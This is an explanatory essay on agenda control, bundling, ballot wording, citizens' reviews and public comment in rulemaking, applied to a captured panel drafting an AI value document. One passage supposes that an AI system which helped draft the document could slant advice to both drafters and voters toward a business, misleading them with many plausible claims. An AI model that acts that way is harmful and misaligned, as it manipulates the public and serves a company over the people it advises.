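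These results assume a single setter with no rival, and a deadline and voter preferences that everyone knows. "Enough rounds" may also mean a great many. Where voters judge texts by their distance from what they want, each round can move the text outward by no more than twice the radius of the yolk, the same limit as with short-sighted voters. Drafters with three rounds and an electorate that largely agrees will therefore not move the text far from the electorate's center. Even so, interest groups act as though procedural power is worth paying for. Ali and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Alexander Fouirnaies, which found that these groups give more campaign money to legislators who have it.

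### What happens without a deadline

Diermeier and Fong (2010), in *Legislative Bargaining with Reconsideration*, found that being able to reopen the text forever can leave a setter worse off. In their example, three legislators divide ten indivisible dollars, and one of them, the setter, makes all the proposals and also votes. The fallback gives the setter $3, the second member $3 and the third member $4. If one vote settled the matter, the setter would propose $7 for herself, $3 for the second member and nothing for the third. The second member would lose nothing and would agree.

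If the setter is very likely to get another chance, the second member has to consider what he would propose next. If the third member has been left with nothing, the setter could propose keeping all ten dollars. The third member would have nothing to lose, and indifferent members vote yes in this model, so the two of them would pass it. To protect her own share, the second member therefore rejects any plan that leaves the third with less than $3, and the third protects the second's share for the same reason. The setter ends up with $4 and the others with $3 each.

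The same thing happens with Ana, Ben and Cara. Ali and colleagues use a version of the open-ended model in which the process stops when the setter proposes no change or loses a vote. Once y is in force, the voters know that accepting x would soon lead to w. Ben and Cara prefer y to w, so they reject x. The group stays at y, and the drafters get no more than a single vote would have given them.

A setter therefore does best with several rounds and a firm deadline. Ali and colleagues suggest that she may create a crisis to impose a deadline, or tie her proposal to something that already has one, such as a limit on government debt. The finding that a setter is restrained when there is no deadline also has weak points. Diermeier and Fong assume a finite set of options, and they acknowledge other equilibria in which a setter who randomizes her proposals eventually gets everything, though these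 disappear if the legislature must first agree to take up the subject.

A national referendum on a value document would have only one round, so the main danger is bundling. A panel that put successive drafts to a vote before a fixed launch date would be closer to Ali and colleagues' model. If the public could revise the document every year indefinitely, Diermeier and Fong's reasoning would fit better, although each version would also do some good or harm while it was in force.

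A setter who stays in office can also reward and punish. In Dahm and Glazer's model, one setter makes proposals to three legislators in two successive periods, and every policy they adopt taxes each of them a third of a dollar. In the second period he needs only two votes, so he can leave one legislator to pay the tax and receive nothing. By threatening to leave out anyone who opposes him in the first period, he can get all three to pass a policy that hurts all three. A legislator who casts the only no vote doesn't stop the policy and ensures that she is left out later. When Senator James Buckley tried to remove 44 public works projects from a bill in committee, the members rejected his amendments but cut projects in his home state. A secret ballot may not be enough to protect legislators, but Dahm and Glazer find that entitlements weaken the threat, because they leave the setter less to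 withhold, and that voting one at a time helps legislators resist.

### A flying club chooses its planes

In *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978), Michael Levine and Charles Plott describe trying out agenda control on a large flying club they belonged to. The club was about to choose its fleet by majority vote at a single meeting. Earlier discussions had cut the possibilities from hundreds of thousands to a few hundred, and members held strong, conflicting views about those. Levine and Plott shaped the agenda by writing a series of questions that would narrow the choice step by step, and the club ended up with the kind of fleet the two men wanted.

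A simplified example shows how the first question can decide the outcome. Suppose 40 percent of a flying club's members want only small planes, 35 percent want only large ones, and 25 percent want a mixture. Everyone who wants a single size has the mixture as second choice, and those who want the mixture prefer small planes to large. In a direct vote, the mixture would beat small planes by 60 to 40 and large planes by 65 to 35. But suppose the club first votes on whether the fleet should have one size of plane or two. If members vote for the side that includes their favorite, one size wins by 75 to 25, and small planes then beat large ones. If the first question had instead been whether to buy any large planes, members would have voted yes, and the mixture would have won the next vote.

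After the club's decision, Levine and Plott ran laboratory experiments in which groups voted through different sequences of questions. They paid each participant according to the option the group chose, so they knew everyone's preferences in advance. Groups with the same preferences reached different decisions under different agendas. Their model let some participants vote for the set of options containing their favorite, others avoid the set containing the worst option, and others go by each set's average value. It did not assume that people reason backward from the last vote. They concluded that controlling the agenda alone can sometimes control the decision, but they did not claim to know how wide the range of such cases was.

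People steered in this way may not object. In *Mechanism Design with Public Goods*, Plott and Merlob report experiments in which a designer used subcommittees, chairs and voting rules to move groups toward the designer's own preferences, and the participants thought the process was fair. Voters' satisfaction is therefore poor evidence that nobody has arranged the options.

### Did the choice of model defeat the Australian republic?

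This influence is much harder to detect in real votes than in a laboratory, because nobody knows the voters' full rankings. Australia's referendum of November 1999 is a well-known disputed case. The year before, a convention of 152 delegates, half of them elected by the public, supported a republic in principle by 89 votes to 52. Republicans disagreed about how to choose a president to replace the Queen and her governor-general. Many Australians wanted to elect the president themselves, but the convention voted 73 to 57, with 22 abstentions, for a president appointed by a two-thirds majority of Parliament. In the referendum, voters could accept this version of a republic or keep the monarchy. About 55 percent voted no, and the proposal did not win a majority in any state.

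Many republicans believe that the choice of model decided the result. Polls had found more support for a republic than for this way of appointing its president. Some advocates of direct election campaigned for a no vote alongside monarchists, urging people to reject a "politicians' republic". The question combined whether to have a republic with how to choose its head, so people who disagreed about the monarchy could unite against the package.

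The other reading is that the proposal would probably have failed with any model. Australians had approved only eight of the 42 constitutional amendments previously put to them, and an amendment needs a majority in at least four of the six states as well as nationwide. The prime minister, John Howard, opposed the change. Voters also rejected a separate question about a new preamble by an even larger margin, although it had nothing to do with choosing a president. Direct election would also have had opponents, including republicans who feared that an elected president would rival the prime minister.

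If about 5 percent of voters had switched, the republicans would have won a national majority, so they could well have lost the popular vote because of the model. It is less certain that direct election would have done better, because Australia has never held a vote between that option and the monarchy. The choice of model can be explained without assuming that the convention was captured, since the main republican organization supported appointment by Parliament. But Howard, who favored keeping the monarchy, had little reason to regret a proposal that divided his opponents.

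### Remedies and their costs

Single-subject rules limit bundling. Florida's constitution restricts most citizen-proposed amendments to one subject, and Switzerland has a similar requirement for popular initiatives. A strict rule would have forced the panel to submit its privacy clause and its steering clause separately, but a lenient judge might decide that both concern the treatment of users and let them stay together. Because judges decide what belongs together, the rule gives an outside party another small group to influence. It also does nothing about a bad fallback, and the drafters can still decide which subjects reach the ballot.

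Shepsle (1979), in *Institutional Arrangements and Equilibrium in Multidimensional Voting Models*, considered voting on one dimension at a time, as in clause-by-clause voting, as a response to McKelvey's result. If people's views on each question don't depend on the answers to the others, and anyone can propose amendments, each question settles at the position of its own median voter and the cycles disappear. But if only the captured panel can make proposals, it can still exploit the fallback on each clause. With the fallback at 10 and the median at 50 on every question, ten separate votes could produce ten clauses at 90.

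Voting on clauses separately can also defeat good compromises. Imagine three clauses, each worth +4 to a different one of three equal groups and −1 to the other two. Each clause fails by two groups to one, even though adopting all three would leave every group better off by 2. Clauses that pass separately may also conflict. A majority might decide in one vote that the AI system must always explain its refusals to users, and in another that it must never reveal a business's instructions. When those instructions are the reason for a refusal, the system cannot obey both clauses. Somebody must then reconcile them, which means drafting text that voters have not approved.

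Rival drafts remove the panel's monopoly on proposals. New Zealand did something like this with its electoral system. In 1992 voters answered separate questions about whether they wanted a change and which of four alternatives they preferred. The most popular alternative then beat the existing system in a binding 1993 referendum, with about 54 percent of the vote. Australians who favored a republic never had a comparable chance to choose a model before the final vote. Choosing among rival drafts takes longer and requires more effort from voters, and someone still has to decide which alternatives to include.

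The counting rule also affects which draft wins. If 60 percent of voters want a document that favors users but split evenly between two versions of it, each version gets 30 percent and a draft that favors businesses wins with 40. The companies could create this split by paying for the second version themselves. Ranked ballots or head-to-head votes between drafts make this tactic much less effective. But they cannot remove a true majority cycle, so when several questions are at stake, the voting method may still determine which draft wins.

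In Switzerland, citizens who collect 100,000 signatures can force a vote on a constitutional amendment, and Parliament may put a counter-proposal on the same ballot. Voters can approve both and say which they prefer if both pass. Until 1987 they could not vote yes to both, which split the supporters of change and helped the status quo.

In the one-issue model, allowing a counter-proposal discourages extreme initiatives. Suppose the fallback is 10, the median voter's favorite is 50, and a citizens' group proposes 80. A parliament that wants as little change as possible can win by offering 21, which is slightly closer to 50 than 80 is. If the group had proposed 55, parliament could have gone no lower than about 46. A group that expects a reply therefore has a reason to stay near the median. But whoever may reply gains power over the result whenever the first proposal is far from what voters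 want. For a value document, giving the developer that right would let it make the final proposal. An independent assembly would be safer, but the companies would then have reason to court its members as well as the panel's.

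## Can drafters steer approval through wording, summaries and persuasion?

Voters often know little about the measures in front of them, although most models of agenda control assume that they know what a draft would do. Jay Barth, Craig Burnett and Janine Parry surveyed more than 1,500 Arkansas adults shortly before the 2014 and 2016 elections. They concluded that only about one voter in four was aware of any measure on the coming ballot, according to *Ballot measures* (2022), a research roundup by The Journalist's Resource. A value document may be long and technical, so many people would vote on it knowing only a summary, a few campaign messages and the names of some supporters.

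### What voters can infer about a draft they have not read

Lupia's *Busy Voters, Agenda Control, and the Power of Information* (1992) changes Romer and Rosenthal's model so that voters know what happens if they reject the draft, but cannot see the draft's position and are unsure what the drafters want. Even slight uncertainty about the text removes the drafters' reason to compromise, because a concession that voters cannot see wins no votes. The drafters therefore do best by proposing the version they most prefer.

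In the earlier example with a fallback of 10, a median voter at 50 who could read the draft would reject anything above 90. Now suppose she can't read it and thinks it equally likely to be at 60 or at 100. She votes yes because she expects the draft to be 30 points from her favorite on average, while the fallback is 40 points away. If the draft turns out to be at 100, she is worse off than under the fallback. Her right to vote no didn't protect her because she didn't know she should reject this draft.

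In Lupia's model, when voters have no other information, the result depends on what they expect the draft to contain rather than on its contents. The further the fallback if the draft fails is from what the median voter wants, the more likely she is to approve the draft despite her uncertainty.

Voters can learn something about a draft from the cost of proposing it. Suppose the fallback is 40, and getting a text onto the ballot is so expensive that nobody would do it for a change of 20 points or less. Voters then know that any draft they see is below 20 or above 60. A voter at 45 is 5 points from the fallback and at least 15 from the draft, so she can safely vote no without reading it. So can everyone else between 30 and 50. Voters outside that range still have to guess where the draft is, but among fewer possibilities.

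A trustworthy endorser can also help by telling voters which side of the fallback the draft is on. If the fallback is 70 and the companies try to move the document to 90, a consumer group only has to announce that the draft favors businesses more than the current document does, and a median voter at 50 will reject it. The same announcement is much less useful when the fallback is 10, because it would be true of both a draft at 50, which she would love, and a draft at 100.

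If voters learn what the drafters want, they can work out what the hidden draft must be and will never approve it by mistake. But in Lupia's model the drafters still propose their favorite, because voters would not believe in a concession they couldn't see. Exposing the captured panel would therefore save voters from a draft at 100 but leave them with the fallback at 10.

Lupia tested part of this in the laboratory. The option that an informed majority would have chosen won 22 of 40 elections (55 percent) when participants had no cue, 69 of 80 (86 percent) when they could see that the setter had paid to make a proposal, and 37 of 40 when everyone had full information. With the payment cue, the share of individual votes that matched an informed choice rose much less, from 67 to 73 percent. Some of the improvement in outcomes may come from setters who declined to pay and so left the fallback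 in force, because Lupia counts an uncontested fallback as the majority's choice.

The panel of seven would give voters no such signal, because its members' job is to write a draft and they pay nothing to submit it. Voters would learn more from the companies' spending on a yes campaign, if they could see who was paying.

### Five insurance measures in California

In November 1988 Californians voted on five rival measures about car insurance and related legal fees. The campaigns spent more than $81 million, over three-quarters of it on the insurance industry's side, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Voters Splitting Evenly on Nader's Prop. 103*. The industry also funded groups that looked like consumer organizations. The choice was confusing, which made the vote a good test of whether people with little knowledge can vote as if they had more.

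For *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias* (1994), Lupia asked voters what the measures would do and where the insurance industry stood on them. People who knew few details but did know the industry's position voted almost exactly like the best-informed group, differing by at most 2.5 percentage points on each of the five measures. People who knew neither differed from that group by 8 to 49 points. However, Lupia's knowledge scale gave credit for some answers that people had left blank. When this is corrected, the contrast shrinks, with gaps of 3 to 8 points for those who knew the industry's position and 11 to 36 points for those who knew neither.

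The better-funded side lost. Proposition 103, which the consumer advocate Ralph Nader backed and the insurers opposed, passed with 51.1 percent of the vote, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Final Election Vote Returns*. The industry's no-fault plan, Proposition 104, received only 25.3 percent.

California's drivers had an easy cue, since most of them could guess that insurers wanted something different from what they did. Voters judging a captured panel's draft would see the panel's name on it, not the companies'. Lupia (2004), summarizing work with Mathew McCubbins, says that without outside safeguards, advice persuades a listener only if she thinks the adviser more likely than not shares her interests and may know something she doesn't. The advice helps her only if those beliefs are also true. A panel with a reputation for independence easily meets the conditions for persuading people,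 and if four of its members secretly serve someone else, its recommendation will mislead them. Checking advisers' statements or punishing lies can make up for a lack of trust. In experiments where participants predicted coin tosses with help from an adviser who might gain from their mistakes, sufficient penalties or verification led them to believe the advice and choose well.

Voting like well-informed people may not make someone more likely to vote for what they want. *The Dilemma of Direct Democracy* (Burnett, Garrett and McCubbins) reports a 2008 exit poll of 1,002 San Diego voters on Proposition 7, which would have made utilities generate half their power from renewable sources by 2025. As in Lupia's study, people who knew that the utilities opposed the measure voted much like those who knew basic facts about it. Most people in every group voted consistently with their own stated views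 on energy, but neither of these two groups did so more often than uninformed voters.

Supporters of renewable energy voted against Proposition 7 far more often than opponents of renewable energy voted for it. Burnett and colleagues suspect that people facing a complicated proposal cast a "defensive no", though some supporters may simply have thought this measure was a bad one. Voters who reject what they don't understand are harder to trick into approving a draft at 100, but they don't hinder companies that already like the document in force.

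### Titles, summaries and campaigns

Someone has to write the ballot's description of the draft. One clause, for example, lets the AI system steer users toward a business's own products without telling them. An official summary could truthfully say either that businesses may tailor the system to their customers or that the system may promote products to people who do not know it is doing so.

Experiments suggest that ballot wording can matter a good deal. According to The Journalist's Resource, Ted Rossier asked 502 American adults about a hypothetical tax increase for schools. Sixty percent supported it when the ballot called it an additional "one cent per dollar", but only a third did when the ballot called it "a 22 percent increase". Hillary Shulman and colleagues had 240 registered voters in Ohio vote on real but little-publicized measures from other states. The voters tended to approve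 measures written in simple language, and to vote no or abstain when the text was full of jargon. A captured panel could use this by writing a plain summary for a draft it wanted and a dense one for a revision it hoped voters would reject.

Rewording a ballot title can also change a result without changing voters' views of the measure. In an experiment on a contested issue that voters understood fairly well, *Ballot Titles and Voter Decision Making on Ballot Questions* found that rewording the title had strong effects, mainly because people who had supported the measure abstained.

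These effects weaken when voters hear from other sources. Before California's 2010 election, a court ordered changes to the official wording of two propositions, but Fresno County failed to make them. Binder, Childers and Johnson (2015), in *Campaigns and the Mitigation of Framing Effects on Voting Behavior*, used the error to compare the two versions. They concluded that wording affects a measure's success when the public is paying little attention. They found no significant effect for Proposition 23, which sought to overturn the state's global-warming law and set off a vigorous campaign. In a survey experiment with about 6,100 Americans, telling people which prominent groups had endorsed a measure greatly reduced the influence of its ballot text, even on contentious social issues. In a smaller follow-up, only 6 percent of participants clicked on a link to the measure's full text right below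 the summary.

Opponents may have an advantage once voters hear their arguments. Joshua Dyck and Shanna Pearson-Merkowitz gave short arguments for or against ballot measures to 956 Massachusetts voters and a national sample of 1,000 adults. Across six issues, the arguments against cut support by about 9 to 24 percentage points, and the arguments in favor had smaller effects. So a captured draft is at some risk of rejection if even one well-known group reads it closely and objects. But a value document might contain a hundred clauses, and a campaign could cover only a handful, leaving the official summary largely unchallenged on the rest.

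One answer is to have someone other than the drafters write the summary, as California does by having the attorney general's office describe citizens' initiatives. *Ballot Language Wars Reshape Major Referendums Before a Single Vote Is Cast*, from the conservative news site The Daily Signal, describes a dispute from August 2026 over a voter-identification measure. Attorney General Rob Bonta changed the wording from "establishes" additional identification and citizenship requirements to "prohibits citizens from voting" unless they show government identification. A judge sided with Bonta's office, and the campaign for the measure appealed. An outsider who wants to influence the drafters can also try to influence the office that writes the summary.

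### When one influence reaches both drafters and voters

Most theories of referendums take voters' preferences as fixed. Leemann (2011), in *When the Dog Walks the Owner?*, warns that if political parties can shape those preferences, a popular vote may be little more than a ritual. In data on 426 Swiss bills and proposals, he found no systematic evidence that parties were abusing referendums. The possibility matters more if the people who shape voters' opinions also shaped the draft.

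The chance that a captured text takes effect is the chance that someone captures the drafters multiplied by the chance that the ratifiers then pass the captured draft. The figures below are illustrative, not estimates.

| Case | Drafters captured | Ratifiers wrongly pass a captured draft | Captured text takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate advice | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| The same system advises both | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 |
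| Same system, better-protected drafters | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.08 |
| Same system, plus some independent advice | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.06 |

In the first case, the ratifiers get separate advice and reject nine out of ten captured drafts. In the second, the system that swayed the drafters also advises the ratifiers, and the risk of adopting a captured draft is eight times as high, even though the drafters are no easier to capture. Halving the chance of capture would still leave that risk four times as high as in the first case.

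The probabilities in the second column are easy to misjudge. Suppose a government tests its ratifiers on drafts that contain honest mistakes, and they wrongly pass one in ten. Even that low error rate doesn't show how they would treat a flaw that their own adviser had helped introduce and would explain away if they asked about it.

The shared adviser could be a respected professor or a trade association. AI systems make the problem more likely because one model can talk to any number of people, and officials and deliberating groups already use such systems to help write regulations and joint statements. With a value document, panel members might draft with help from the AI system that the document governs, and voters might then ask that system what the document means. If training had biased the system toward the business, both groups would get slanted help even if nobody had planned it. A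 company that could adjust the system would no longer need separate campaigns to reach seven drafters and 20 million voters.

### How far AI can move opinion

The largest recent test, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), covered 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. In the experiments on political attitudes, participants rated their agreement with a policy position from 0 to 100 before and after exchanging messages with a persuader for about 15 minutes. A control group chatted about something neutral. AI systems moved opinion 8.2 points more than ordinary people did and 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters, who had researched the issues in advance and could earn bonuses for doing well. Of the people who initially opposed the position, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24 to 34 percent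 across the groups of human persuaders.

The AI systems' advantage seems to come from the amount of information they give. They made about 37 checkable claims in each conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited them to human message lengths and typing speeds, the number fell to about 12, and they did no better than debaters who had practiced against them. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. The share of false claims was almost unrelated to participants' sense that the other side had made things up. An assistant explaining a long draft could therefore mislead voters with many plausible details, and they would probably feel they had learned a lot.

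Most of the persuasive effect fades over several months. When Hackenburg and colleagues questioned 2,782 of the participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had dropped from 7.3 points to a level indistinguishable from zero. More of the effect remains over shorter periods. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that 36 to 42 percent of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month, and that conversations were 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a written AI message. In an immigration experiment with 5,198 participants, reported in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), a chatbot and a video of a human advocate both still had an effect after five weeks.

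Persuasion in the final weeks before a referendum only has to last until voting day. Requiring a second vote six months later would give much of the effect time to wear off, if the persuasion had stopped. It would do less to undo persuasion of the drafters, because a clause that a panel member was persuaded to accept in March stays in the draft even if she has returned to her old opinion by September.

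Reading an AI summary can change people's views, even if they never argue with a chatbot. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), 2,004 participants looked at mock search results on publicly debated issues. Those who saw an AI summary shifted their attitudes and policy support toward its position. Summaries at the top of the page shifted attitudes more than those in the middle, but placement made no such difference to policy support.

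Studies of writing assistants are more directly relevant to drafting. Participants in *Reactive Writers* (2026) wrote with an assistant that offered opinionated suggestions. They accepted only ideas they agreed with, but the assistant had chosen which ideas they saw, much as an agenda setter chooses the options put to voters. A drafter could agree with every sentence of a text and still produce one that reflects the assistant's slant. *Reactive Writers* also cites earlier experiments in which autocomplete systems shifted both what people wrote and the attitudes they later reported. Its own evidence on how this happens is not strictly causal, and the effect may depend on the assistant having a clear slant.

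None of this research measured effects on expert drafters. The participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments were online survey-takers who had agreed to talk with a stranger about policy. A panel member may have years of experience with the subject, colleagues who disagree with her, and weeks to check what an assistant told her. She may also have come to trust that assistant through daily use, which a single conversation can't reproduce. It isn't obvious which of these differences matters more.

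The evidence on ratification votes is just as indirect. A 13-point shift on an agreement scale does not mean that 13 percent of people would vote differently. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that AI conversations raised the signing of real petitions by more than 10 percentage points, but the conversations that changed attitudes most were not the ones that changed behavior most. In a real campaign, people would also hear the other side, perhaps from another AI system, and many would never have a long conversation about the measure. Hackenburg and colleagues add that even if both sides have equal access to persuasive AI, the companies that build it can favor one side by deciding what it will argue for. The experiments make a shared influence plausible but do not measure its size, and the 0.8 in the table could be far too high.

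### Citizens who study the measure for everyone else

Oregon has tried giving voters advice that comes from neither campaign. In its Citizens' Initiative Review, a panel of 20 to 24 registered voters, chosen at random to reflect the electorate, spends four or five days studying one ballot measure. The panelists question advocates on both sides and independent experts, then write one page with the key facts and the best arguments for and against the measure. The state prints the page in the pamphlet it mails to every registered voter.

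Gastil, Ársælsson and colleagues (2023), in *Deliberative panels as a source of public knowledge*, pooled survey experiments on 13 such reviews in Oregon and four other states, with 10,872 voters. Voters who had not seen the citizens' page answered 44 percent of true-or-false questions about the measure correctly, compared with about 60 percent for those who had, though the paper elsewhere puts the gain at about 10 points. Democrats and Republicans learned about equally. Readers of the page also outscored readers of the official voter guide, 50 percent to 44, so some of the benefit seems to come from who wrote the page and how. On a few individual facts, readers of the page did worse than non-readers, but none of those differences remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

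Better knowledge does not always change the outcome. The first review, in 2010, considered Measure 73, which lengthened minimum sentences for some repeat offenders. About 70 percent of voters supported it in September. The panel heard about consequences that even its proponents had not fully considered, and came out against it by 21 to 3. In a survey experiment, Gastil found that reading the panel's statement doubled the number of people at least leaning against the measure, which passed anyway. (It was also the only one of the 13 reviews for which the later study found no gain in factual knowledge.)

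A persuasive statement may not be enough to change the result if too few voters read it. Suppose 40 percent of voters read it, roughly the share who had even heard of the review that year. If support among everyone else stays at 70 percent, support among readers must fall below 20 percent to defeat the measure. A review is more likely to decide the outcome when the vote is close, or when newspapers and campaigns repeat the panel's findings.

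Gastil (2014), in *Beyond Endorsements and Partisan Cues*, argues that a panel like this gives voters a better shortcut than a party or an interest group can, because its members are ordinary voters who have studied the question. Such a panel is also harder to capture than a drafting panel, because nobody knows who will serve until the draw and the members go home within a week. An outsider seeking influence would do better to approach the bodies that last longer, such as the commission that picks which measures to review and the organization that runs the sessions.

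The reviewers cannot amend the measure or add a better one to the ballot, so if the fallback is bad enough, they may have to tell voters that a captured draft is still better. They could also tell voters how far the draft goes, which voters cannot learn from the simple endorsements in Lupia's model. For a value document, twenty-four reviewers with five days to read a long technical text would be tempted to ask an AI system for help. If they chose the one that had helped to write the text, their review would be less independent and would do little to lower the 0.8.

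## Does public comment change a draft that insiders have shaped?

Public comment, unlike a vote, leaves the final decision with the drafters. If the panel of seven published its value document for comment without a public vote, the four captured members would judge objections to their own draft.

Much of the evidence on public comment comes from US federal agencies, which have had to accept it on most new rules since 1946. Susan Yackee (2012), in *The Politics of Ex Parte Lobbying*, cites an estimate that agency rules make up more than 90 percent of American laws.

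### From first contact to final rule

A federal rule begins inside an agency, where officials gather facts and write a proposal. This can take months or years, during which they may talk privately to companies, state governments, campaign groups or anyone else. If the rule is important enough, the White House budget office reviews the proposal before the public sees it.

The agency then publishes the proposal with an explanatory preamble and invites anyone to comment in writing. After considering the comments, officials revise the text, and the budget office may review it again. The agency then publishes the final rule, which has the force of law, along with its replies to the main comments. People harmed by the rule can ask a court to strike it down.

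The duty to reply comes mostly from judges. Since the 1970s they have read the 1946 Administrative Procedure Act as requiring agencies to give reasons for rejecting comments that challenge a rule's factual or legal basis (Wagner, West and colleagues, *Deliberative Rulemaking*, 2021). An agency can therefore reject a request that a million people support, but it takes a legal risk if it ignores a serious objection, even from one engineer.

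The threat of a lawsuit most helps groups that can afford to sue. A group that files no comment generally loses the right to raise its objection in court. Even when groups do comment, a court may never review the rule. Wendy Wagner (2012), in *Revisiting the Impact of Judicial Review on Agency Rulemakings*, found that courts reviewed only 8 percent of 90 air-pollution rules from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA).

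### Why the final rule must resemble the proposal

Courts also require a final rule to be a "logical outgrowth" of the proposal, meaning that people who read the proposal could have anticipated any changes. If they could not have, the agency has to publish a new proposal and take comments again.

Suppose an agency, after long talks with factory owners, proposes that their factories cut emissions of a chemical by 30 percent. If comments persuade officials that 35 percent would be better, they can change the number. But if comments persuade them that only a 90 percent cut would protect people living nearby, a court might decide that nobody could have expected so large a change. The officials would then have to start the comment process again or settle for a number closer to 30.

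Fundamental objections to a draft are harder for an agency to accept than small ones. Wagner, Barnes and Peters (2011), in *Rulemaking in the Shade*, point out that companies that have already negotiated the main features of a proposal will mostly ask for changes of detail. Public-interest groups that see the text for the first time may object to its whole approach. It can be quicker for an agency to reject those objections and risk a lawsuit than to start again.

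Removing a clause is usually easier than replacing it. In *Long Island Care at Home v. Coke* (2007), the Supreme Court let the Labor Department drop part of a proposal without a new round of comments, because readers of any proposal should realize that the agency might decide against it. This makes it legally easier for a company to get a requirement removed than for a group to get one added that the drafters left out.

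The logical-outgrowth rule also protects the public, because it makes captured officials reveal early what they intend to do. Otherwise they could publish a harmless proposal, collect harmless comments and then issue the regulation their patrons wanted. Officials still have some control over how much the rule limits them, since a proposal that asks for views on several alternatives leaves room to adopt any of them, while a proposal that mentions only one leaves much less.

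### Whose comments make a difference?

Marissa Golden's *Interest Groups in the Rule-Making Process* (1998), an early study, examined comments on eleven proposed rules from three agencies. Businesses sent most of the comments at two of the agencies, but Golden found no sign that officials gave businesses undue weight, which is fairly reassuring about capture. Her findings on the power of comment were discouraging, because officials seldom changed the core of a proposal, though they were more willing to make changes when commenters agreed with each other.

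In *Formal procedures, informal processes, accountability and responsiveness in bureaucratic policy making*, West (2004) studied 42 rules and also concluded that public comment has only a limited effect on how responsive agencies are. Officials learn from comments what the affected groups want, and may also learn of a conflict they will have to settle with the politicians who oversee them.

Jason and Susan Yackee (2006) analyzed almost 1,700 comments on more than 30 rules from 1994 to 2001 and found that only business commenters influenced the final rules. Their influence grew with their share of the comments. Most of the rules were obscure and drew few comments, so the result may not apply to the few rules that make the news. But an outside party that wanted to shape a text quietly would probably prefer an obscure rule.

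Business influence through comments is not always a sign of capture. A manufacturer may know that a proposed test would damage the equipment it is supposed to check, and an honest official would want to know that. A comment's influence also depends on what it requests. Stuart Shapiro, in *When Will They Listen*, found that requests for clearer language led to changes more than half the time, and that requests for a different policy succeeded significantly less often.

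In an interview with the Niskanen Center, the political scientist Maraam Dwidar reported that agencies do change rules after public comments, especially comments from coalitions of varied organizations. An official has reason to take a point more seriously when a chemical company and a wildlife charity both make it than when only the company does.

That reasoning fails if the company funds the charity. *Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021) combined data on corporate grants to nonprofits with data on comments on federal rules from 2003 to 2016. After receiving a company's grant, a nonprofit was more likely to comment on the same rules as the company, and its comments were more similar to the company's than other nonprofits' comments were. When a company's grantees had also commented, the agency's discussion of the final rule more closely resembled the company's comments.

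The grants are legal but hard to trace, so officials may not know that two apparently independent commenters are connected. Companies may also give to groups that already agree with them, so the money may not have changed anyone's mind. Officials would still overestimate how much independent support the companies had.

### Before the proposal

Public comment does less to counter early influence if the people who helped shape the proposal also submit most of the comments. Wagner, Barnes and Peters examined this in the EPA's 90 rules on toxic air pollutants, using the agency's logs of meetings, calls and letters.

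Before the EPA published a proposal, its staff had an average of 178 contacts with outside groups about it. About half of these were answers to official requests for information. The informal contacts averaged 84 per rule with industry, nine with state regulators and 0.7 with public-interest groups. Wagner, Barnes and Peters quote earlier research in which a corporate official described spending about nine months on a 300-page draft regulation and giving it to the EPA before the agency had really started work.

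The comment period was only slightly more balanced. Industry sent more than 81 percent of the comments and commented on every rule, while public-interest groups sent 4 percent and commented on fewer than half. The EPA made changes in response to just over half of the significant issues commenters raised, and 83 percent of the significant changes weakened the rule.

Public comment did change these proposals, but mostly in the direction that the best-connected insiders wanted. But if the proposals had already given industry everything it wanted, it would not have needed to weaken them further. Its early influence may have been incomplete, or the EPA may have started with strict proposals because it expected to give ground. Wagner, Barnes and Peters could not test these explanations by comparing the proposals with what the agency would have written alone, because outside groups became involved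 before the first draft. They also counted changes but could not measure how much each one mattered.

Susan Yackee tried to measure the effect of private contact more directly. She surveyed 133 people who had replied to early notices asking for ideas on 19 transportation rules. About 39 percent had also spoken privately with officials. She then checked whether the agency's next step on each rule moved toward more or less regulation, and whether each person had wanted that. People with private contact had an estimated 82 percent chance of getting the direction they wanted, compared with 58 percent for the others.

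Private contact seemed to matter even more for stopping a rule than for shaping one. It raised the chance of the desired outcome by an estimated 41 percentage points on the seven rules that agencies eventually withdrew, compared with 18 points on the twelve that they completed. Yackee treats this comparison as only suggestive because the samples were small. If it is right, early lobbying partly determines which proposals an agency publishes, and public comment cannot help those it never publishes.

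People who expect to succeed may be more likely to seek private contact, so the contact may not have caused the whole difference. State and federal government participants, mostly from state transportation departments, made up 39 percent of the people with private contact, business made up 31 percent, and other groups made up the rest. The government participants thought their conversations had the most effect.

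Groups can also lobby privately during White House review. Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, studied more than 1,500 rules that went through this review and found that lobbying was associated with changes to the text. Changes were more likely when only business groups lobbied, but not when only public-interest groups did.

Agencies differ a good deal, so the air-pollution rules may be an extreme case. Wagner, West and colleagues followed 125 rules at three agencies from the early 1980s to 2009. All three agencies took attentive groups seriously, and much of the influential discussion happened before or after the formal comment period. The researchers thought the arrangements at the EPA and the workplace-safety agency had serious problems, and saw more promise in those at the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). People who lobby the FCC privately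 about a pending rule must normally file a public summary of what they said.

Extending that requirement to the months before a proposal would let commenters see who had shaped it. But officials need facts that only the regulated companies have, and Susan Yackee warns that disclosure could discourage frank conversations. Agencies could also involve more people early. Sant'Ambrogio and Staszewski argue in *Democratizing Rule Development* that agencies are most open to alternatives, and most in need of outside information, before they publish a proposal. Public-interest groups would still need the money and staff to take part.

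### What a lack of changes can mean

Drafters who expect a strong objection may deal with it in advance, so the amount a text changes after public comment may understate the power of commenting. Brian Libgober's *Strategic Proposals, Endogenous Comments, and Bias in Rulemaking* (2020) models agencies that write proposals with the likely comments in mind. Devin Judge-Lord's *Formalizing the Theory* describes an earlier version of the model, in which officials balance their own view against the wishes of the groups they care about, and a group comments only if it expects the gain to outweigh the effort.

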